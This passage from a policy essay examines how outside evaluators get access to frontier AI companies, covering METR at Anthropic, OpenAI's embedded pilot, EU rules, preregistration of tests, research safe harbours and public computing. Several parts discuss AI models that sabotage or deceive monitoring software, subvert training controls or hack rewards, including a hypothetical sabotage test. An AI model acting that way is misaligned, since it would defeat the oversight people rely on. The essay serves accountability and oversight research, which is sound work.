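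An evaluator who works at several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. Hackers can also target evaluators. In August, METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers tried to reach its internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed, but they failed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident. To reduce the damage from any leak, METR tells only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

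Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of every file an auditor opens, and supervised reading rooms. They also suggest that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside tests. This argument is weak because a company that agrees to a few days of limited testing might still lose more than it gains from deeper access.

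### The September pledges

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. Each company approved what METR could disclose about it and could withdraw without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a company missing from the report never joined or withdrew because it disliked the findings.

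In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to go further by giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge.

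Gyges replied that METR was neither independent nor large enough to be a real check on Anthropic. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the independence rules for accountants.

Social ties have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support a conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to change the public report. This doesn't prove that friendship never softens METR's judgement.

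Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its supervisor. METR therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, as the scientists who needed seed companies' permission did.

Anthropic also partnered with the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 18 September that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture has far more staff than METR, but it earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has less reason than METR to want customers to worry about the technology. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

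OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors that month. They give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less necessary for a finding that a company has broken a safety promise.

### METR's agreement with Anthropic

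Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic said it wanted to be accountable for its decisions but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It chose instead to show the information to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. It was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

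Anthropic gave the team's six members company computers and office space. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that they could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto the team's conclusions. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* notes that the company could require them to redact some sensitive findings.

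On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them, explaining that the evidence could help other developers make faster progress.

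According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or about 28 person-weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Most of this work came before the October announcement, so the report is better evidence about METR's earlier access than about the new agreement.

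METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. One estimate, based on Anthropic's own index of test scores, was 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Because this range is so wide, readers depend heavily on METR's judgement, which the redactions make hard to check.

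METR's access revealed information that outsiders could not have learned from Anthropic's public documents. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, but it misled readers about how close to two that estimate was and how uncertain.

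METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers of the antidepressant trials had no such list. But other researchers can't use the table to check whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

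### OpenAI's November pilot

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces many of the terms. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It could sample checkpoints and read monitoring records, and would set its own priorities within the agreed limits.

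Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, would review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, would help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Goodfire planned to publish some findings, but its main readers would be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which is some evidence of Goodfire's independence.

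The terms of three of the agreements are clear enough to compare.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk reports | Whether models try to subvert their training or controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Duration | Ongoing; the assessment published in November took eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
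| Payment and resources | No payment for the November assessment; free use of Anthropic's models | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who may publish | METR | Apollo, in two reports | Transluce, but nothing about internal-only models |
| What the company may withhold | Any non-public information, in the November assessment | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
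| Who controls access | Anthropic, which can withdraw it | OpenAI, which approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to freely | OpenAI, which approves Transluce's staff and any extra access |

OpenAI gave Apollo four months, which is fairly generous. If all six members of Apollo's team work full-time, that comes to roughly 100 person-weeks, more than three times what METR spent on its November assessment.

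The access was narrower than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees "tell you what you're missing." The academics who studied Facebook with Meta had the same problem.

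Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. It also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. If Apollo can find the system's logs, it can publish the fact. If it can't, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumors, but an employee with bad news may not want the company to know about the conversation.

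Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. The public may therefore learn nothing from Transluce about risks that arise before release, even though those risks were a large part of the case for embedded evaluators. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee. It will publish a list of the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

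OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations had no established standards and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. OpenAI and Transluce plan to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but pointed out that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

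*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo soon used that right to say that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, as EconoTimes reported on 4 December in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion about whether OpenAI's models might act against users. Nightingale had criticised the pilot from the start, so its prediction isn't a new independent judgement, and Apollo still has most of its four months left. But readers of Apollo's results will at least know about the limits.

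### What laws and official commitments require

European law goes furthest toward requiring outside evaluation. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess the risks those models pose, and lets the European Commission demand access to a model and evaluate it. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign it agree to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

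The code requires "appropriate" access for these evaluators without specifying what that is. It says only that appropriate access may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". Charnock and colleagues suggest what each phrase should mean:

| Wording in the code | Suggested access | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Black-box, with minimal information | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
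| State of the art | Grey-box, with substantial information | A large improvement in abilities |
| More innovative processes | White-box, with comprehensive information | A step-change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

This is the researchers' interpretation, and a company could argue that black-box testing is appropriate for almost any model. "Best practice" also depends on what companies currently do, so the standard will rise only if some of them voluntarily offer more.

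California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess it, and a company that used none can comply by reporting that.

The American federal commitments are voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic cited this pledge when it announced METR's access in October.

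OpenAI presents its November pilot as a way to meet its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but an auditor and a safety researcher may do quite different work. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its own testing procedure without checking whether the procedure would detect a dangerous model.

Government institutes also test frontier models, though Britain's AI Security Institute relies on companies to cooperate. It has an advantage over private evaluators because its budget doesn't depend on pleasing those companies, but it still didn't have enough time to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

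### Researchers without an agreement

Most academics have no agreement with an AI company, and the new programmes are far too small to change that. Anthropic gave six METR employees inside access under its agreement, far fewer than the new AI PhDs who enter academia each year.

Academics can use open models to answer many safety questions, such as whether a particular kind of safeguard is easy to remove. The answers may not hold for a frontier model that a company trained differently, and only someone with access to that model can check.

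Academics also have trouble repeating tests on commercial models, because companies update and eventually withdraw the models. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving outsiders lasting access to older versions so that they can replicate published results. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, as EconoTimes reported. The embedded evaluations have so far been hard to repeat. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun METR's analysis, because the company removed evidence needed to do so.

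The companies also choose which organisations to admit, and this influences which questions get answered. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, which are important subjects that the four organisations are well qualified to study. A psychologist studying how months of conversation with a chatbot affect lonely teenagers would need different records, and the pilot offers no way to request them.

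## Which remedies from older fields could work for AI

In older fields, some remedies worked even when companies disliked them, because a regulator, a court, a funder or a group of journal editors had power over the company. AI companies face fewer such pressures. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their embedded evaluators and control what those evaluators can see. In some ways, though, outsiders can test an AI model more easily than they could test a new drug.

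### Giving a regulator the full data

The FDA could catch selective reporting because companies had to send it their trial results before they could sell a drug in the United States. The United States began requiring approval only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937 (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). No American law makes AI companies hand over all their safety-test records before they release a model. The European Commission's power to demand access to a model comes closer, but the Commission has to know what to ask for.

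Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of this work under government supervision, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its training processes, security and records of safety decisions. They would interview staff, see confidential material and publish their conclusions. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At level 1, the best that existed in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2 they have more access and take less on trust. At level 4 they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 soon for the leading ones. METR's later work inside Anthropic had some features of level 2, though METR's November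 assessment covered only one subject.

A drug stays the same after approval, but an AI company may change its model every week, so an audit could be out of date by the time anyone reads it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each finding should list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions, while automated checks would monitor the model itself. Periodic review suits the things that change slowly, but the automated checks are weaker because they can only look for problems that somebody has already thought of.

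Private auditors also lack the FDA's power. A company that pays its auditor and can replace it can also pressure it, and the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard show what can follow. The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving to or from a company they audit. It would also create a public body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Without such a body, AI auditors would have the expertise of drug regulators but little of their authority. Several of the people who wrote the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from it.

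A weak audit may also be worse than none if it makes people less careful. Accountants have long complained of an "expectations gap" because the public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. Labelling each audit with its level should help investors and insurers, but most customers won't look up what level 1 leaves out. Outside testing can still make a model safer when the public misunderstands the testing. British and American government testers have found problems in models before release, and developers then fixed them.

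### A register of planned safety evaluations

Trial registration worked because leading medical journals refused to publish trials that companies had not registered in advance. AI companies report their safety tests mainly in system cards, which they publish themselves when they release a model, so no editor can reject the results. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, found that recent system cards from leading developers said very little about why the company had chosen the tests it reported, or whether it had run others.

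Registration is still very rare in AI. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls it "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". A survey of 635 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) found registration details for none of them, according to Manifund's *PRML Tamper-Evident Pre-Commitment for AI Evaluation Claims*, a funding appeal for a registration tool. But *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, shows that registration is possible. It registered its plan in advance and listed its departures from that plan.

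Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model will sabotage the software that monitors it. Before the first run, it would make an entry like this one, which borrows several fields from the template in Vaccaro (2026), *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*:

| Field | Entry | Who can see it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and dates | Sabotage of monitoring; testing starts 1 March, results due 1 April | Everyone |
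| Main outcome | Number of runs in which the model disables or deceives the monitor | Everyone |
| Decision rule | More than 10 cases in 2,000 runs will delay the release | Everyone |
| Model | Exact version, with its safeguards switched off | Regulator and auditor |
| Test material | 40 scenarios, with full wording, each run 50 times | Regulator and auditor |
| Counting rules | A refusal counts as no sabotage; staff repeat a crashed run once | Regulator and auditor |
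| Earlier attempts | Twelve drafts of the scenarios, tried on two older models | Regulator and auditor |

The company has good reasons to keep some fields in the entry private. Criminals could learn from the scenarios how to defeat the monitor, and the company might accidentally train a later model on them, which would spoil the test. The company can still publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it, to prove that it hasn't rewritten the entry. The register would also make the model's name public when the model comes out.

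Suppose the model sabotages the monitor in 30 of the 2,000 runs, and the company releases the model anyway and leaves the test out of its system card. On 2 April the public entry would show the results as overdue. Readers would know that a sabotage test existed and that its result was missing, but not that the result was bad. The regulator could open the sealed fields and demand the logs. These powers only help if the regulator uses them, and the FDA's failure to collect fines for missing trial results is a discouraging precedent.

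A less obvious way to hide the result is to rerun the test until the model passes. A drug company can't do this quietly, because each attempt takes hundreds of patients and years of work, but an AI company may be able to rerun a test in an afternoon. If the model's true sabotage rate were 0.6%, just over the limit, it would have about a 35% chance of passing one test by luck and an 88% chance of passing at least one of five. If the true rate were 1.5%, the model would almost never pass the same test, however often it was repeated, but the company could change the scenarios.

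Small changes to a test can greatly change its result. In a simulation, Vaccaro tried 2,430 ways of testing whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human habit of letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The results showed strong anchoring, no anchoring, or the opposite effect, depending on choices such as the model and the system prompt.

Cheap tests make registration more necessary, as Vaccaro argues, because nothing else stops researchers from searching for the answer they want. Vaccaro was replying to Horton and colleagues, economists who wrote in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. Registration still doesn't stop a dishonest company from running tests in private and registering only the version that worked. In a registration template, Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose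 their earlier attempts, while accepting that some will lie.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that outside researchers register a test now and run it on a model that hasn't been released yet. They can't try the test on that model beforehand, and adjustments that produce a desired result on one model often fail on the next. A company can't use this method on itself, because it has its next model long before anyone else does. An auditor inside the company could instead compare the registered tests with computer logs of the tests staff actually ran. If a test is inexpensive to run, an auditor who doubts a result can also repeat it.

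A company that updates its model every week also can't write a new entry for every version and every quick experiment. It could instead register a single plan to run the same tests on each version it deploys. Engineers could still experiment freely, but regulators, auditors and large customers would ignore any unregistered test the company cited as evidence of safety. The company would have to register any test it might later want to cite, which is how the journals' rule worked. The incentive to register would be weaker than in medicine, because a drug company can't get approval without trials, while an AI company could cite fewer tests. A regulator would probably have to require a minimum set of tests.

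Registration can't guarantee fair test conditions either. Meta's 2020 election studies had registered plans, yet *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) counts 63 temporary measures that Meta took against harmful content around that time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend a law requiring companies to disclose what experiments they run, even if the results stay private. They acknowledge that such a law might discourage companies from doing the research at all, as American chemical law may discourage testing.

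### A right to test without asking

The NIH agreements with DuPont helped scientists by giving every academic the same standing terms, so DuPont no longer judged each project. When AI companies obstruct unwelcome research, they usually do it through their terms of service and their control over accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* warns that leading companies' terms prohibited independent safety research, and that researchers risked bans or even lawsuits. In July 2023, companies promised the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but the Federation of American Scientists found almost a year later that few had done so.

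In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter calling for a safe harbour. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and a technical one, in which it also promises not to close their accounts. The technical one may matter more, because a researcher without an account can't finish the study. OpenAI extended its protection to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the paper. According to the version published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Meta and Anthropic at the time protected only traditional security research and kept "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith.

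HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, published standard wording on 20 January 2026 that companies can use to promise legal protection to good-faith AI researchers, as SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reported. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* agrees not to sue these researchers and exempts them from terms of service that would interfere with their work. If someone else sues them, the company will confirm on request that the research was in good faith. The statement defines good faith mainly by how researchers behave, so a company can't easily exclude someone for asking an awkward question.

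The wording still leaves large gaps. It binds only companies that adopt it, and only while their programmes are active. It covers research that people report to the company but doesn't settle when they may publish. It also requires them to use their findings primarily to protect the system or its users, so a study of harm to people who never used the system, like the residents who drank DuPont's PFOA, might not qualify. Under the wording, researchers who are unsure should ask the company first, which means they again need permission. A government policy would be harder for a company to withdraw. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security researchers under the main computer-crime law, according to CyberScoop, but this policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits or cover all safety research.

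Criminals could abuse a safe harbour by claiming to be researchers, and an honest researcher could cause harm by publishing a reliable way to get weapons instructions from a model. But a safe harbour lets companies keep their filters on and doesn't excuse anyone who hurts people. Companies can reserve the most dangerous tests for researchers they have checked, and researchers can give companies a fixed period to repair a flaw before publishing it. Brundage and colleagues would go further and protect only people who follow established auditing practices, which would reduce misuse but could exclude a lone academic with a good idea.

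Thousands of outsiders can test a released AI model on the same day without making anyone ill, which was never possible with an unapproved drug. If 500 researchers each had a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, at least one would find it 99% of the time. The real chance would be lower because they would try many of the same things. Their variety should still help most with flaws that the company's own staff never thought to look for. There are good reasons not to rely on public testing alone, however. Brundage and colleagues argue that information available to outsiders is often misleading and may not reveal major risks. Many experts already work for the companies, and outsiders can't see a model that a company uses only internally.

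### Public computing

MOSIS worked because dozens of researchers could share the cost of one production run, and because a commercial factory made their chips. Researchers can share computing power just as easily, and many need to. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four AI chips at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

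The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026) reports that its pilot, which began in January 2024, reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, for a permanent operations centre, mostly for coordination and support. Government, universities and companies provide the computing power, and the NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners, so this public resource depends partly on the industry. The NSF has launched a separate $100 million programme for regional centres, starting with ten (Bennet 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

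Britain gives researchers free use of its public AI computers and plans to expand their capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, according to the UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026). ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research* describes a 2026 call that offered each project up to 1.4 million chip-hours. Over six months, that equals about 320 chips running continuously, or 80 times what the typical academic in the survey could use. The call's listed priorities included fusion, materials and medicine, but not AI safety.

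*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) fairly warns that academics may still be formally free to study frontier systems but lack the means to do it. Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, and 320 chips would support serious work on large open models. Access to closed models is a harder problem, because a public computer can't run Anthropic's or OpenAI's latest model unless the company supplies it.

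Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that researchers study social media data in "clean rooms", like those that hold American census records, with an independent board deciding who can enter. A public computing centre could host frontier models in the same way. Companies would object that each extra copy gives thieves another place to steal the weights, so the centre would need security as good as the companies' own, which would be expensive.

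Public programmes also tend to help universities that are already strong. Allen and Taufer report that about 71% of the users of American national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 came from the most research-intensive universities. Funding may become scarcer too. A senior White House official told Congress in July that federal science funding would fall overall in 2027, even as the government pledged $5 billion for AI in research (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

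### Studies that companies pay for but don't control

DuPont funded the C8 Science Panel but did not control it, because a court settlement fixed the payment and both sides had agreed to accept the findings. A similar lawsuit over AI would come only after many people had been harmed, but a levy on companies could start sooner. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while American federal grants for research on misinformation came to $267 million over four years. They call for more public funding and don't propose a levy, but a 0.15% charge on Meta's research budget would have raised about as much as those grants provided in an average year.

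Voluntary donations are less useful than a levy, even when a company never interferes with the research, because it can give money to scientists whose methods already tend to produce results it likes. These scientists may be honest, but their careers advance faster and their approach spreads. With a levy, the company pays the same amount whoever gets the grant.

Researchers need data as well as money. Exposure to a chatbot is harder to measure than exposure to PFOA, a single chemical that laboratories could measure in blood, because a chatbot changes constantly and people use it in many ways. Company logs could solve much of this problem, because they record who used which version, when and for how long. That is a better record of exposure than the single blood sample most people gave in the C8 project.

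But researchers would have to trust the company to supply complete logs. In an earlier project, Social Science One, Meta gave academics a dataset that lacked nearly half of the users whose political preferences it had identified. The academics discovered the omission only after publishing several papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that it was deliberate. A levy-funded study of AI would therefore need the right to check the logs at their source, with safeguards for users' privacy, much as the C8 project double-checked its blood tests.

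### Compulsory licences

The 1956 decree helped small companies because Bell's patents already described its inventions and the companies needed only permission to use them. AI companies keep much of their most valuable knowledge in weights, training data and unpublished methods, so free access to their patents would give outsiders little.

A duty to license the weights themselves would give outsiders far more, but it would be dangerous. Once many organisations have copies, nobody can recall them, and a criminal who obtained one could train away its safeguards. Companies might also spend less on new models if rivals could demand them. Bell kept filing telephone patents after the decree, but this is only slightly reassuring because Bell had a guaranteed income from callers and AI companies do not.

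A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. It could cover only safety research, just as DuPont's agreements with the NIH left DuPont's commercial rights alone. Researchers could use the model through a secure system without receiving the weights. The duty could also begin with models more than a year behind the best ones, which Brundage and colleagues no longer count as frontier models. Companies would lose little money, and academics could repeat published safety tests on models no longer on sale. They would still have to check separately whether the results hold for the newest models.
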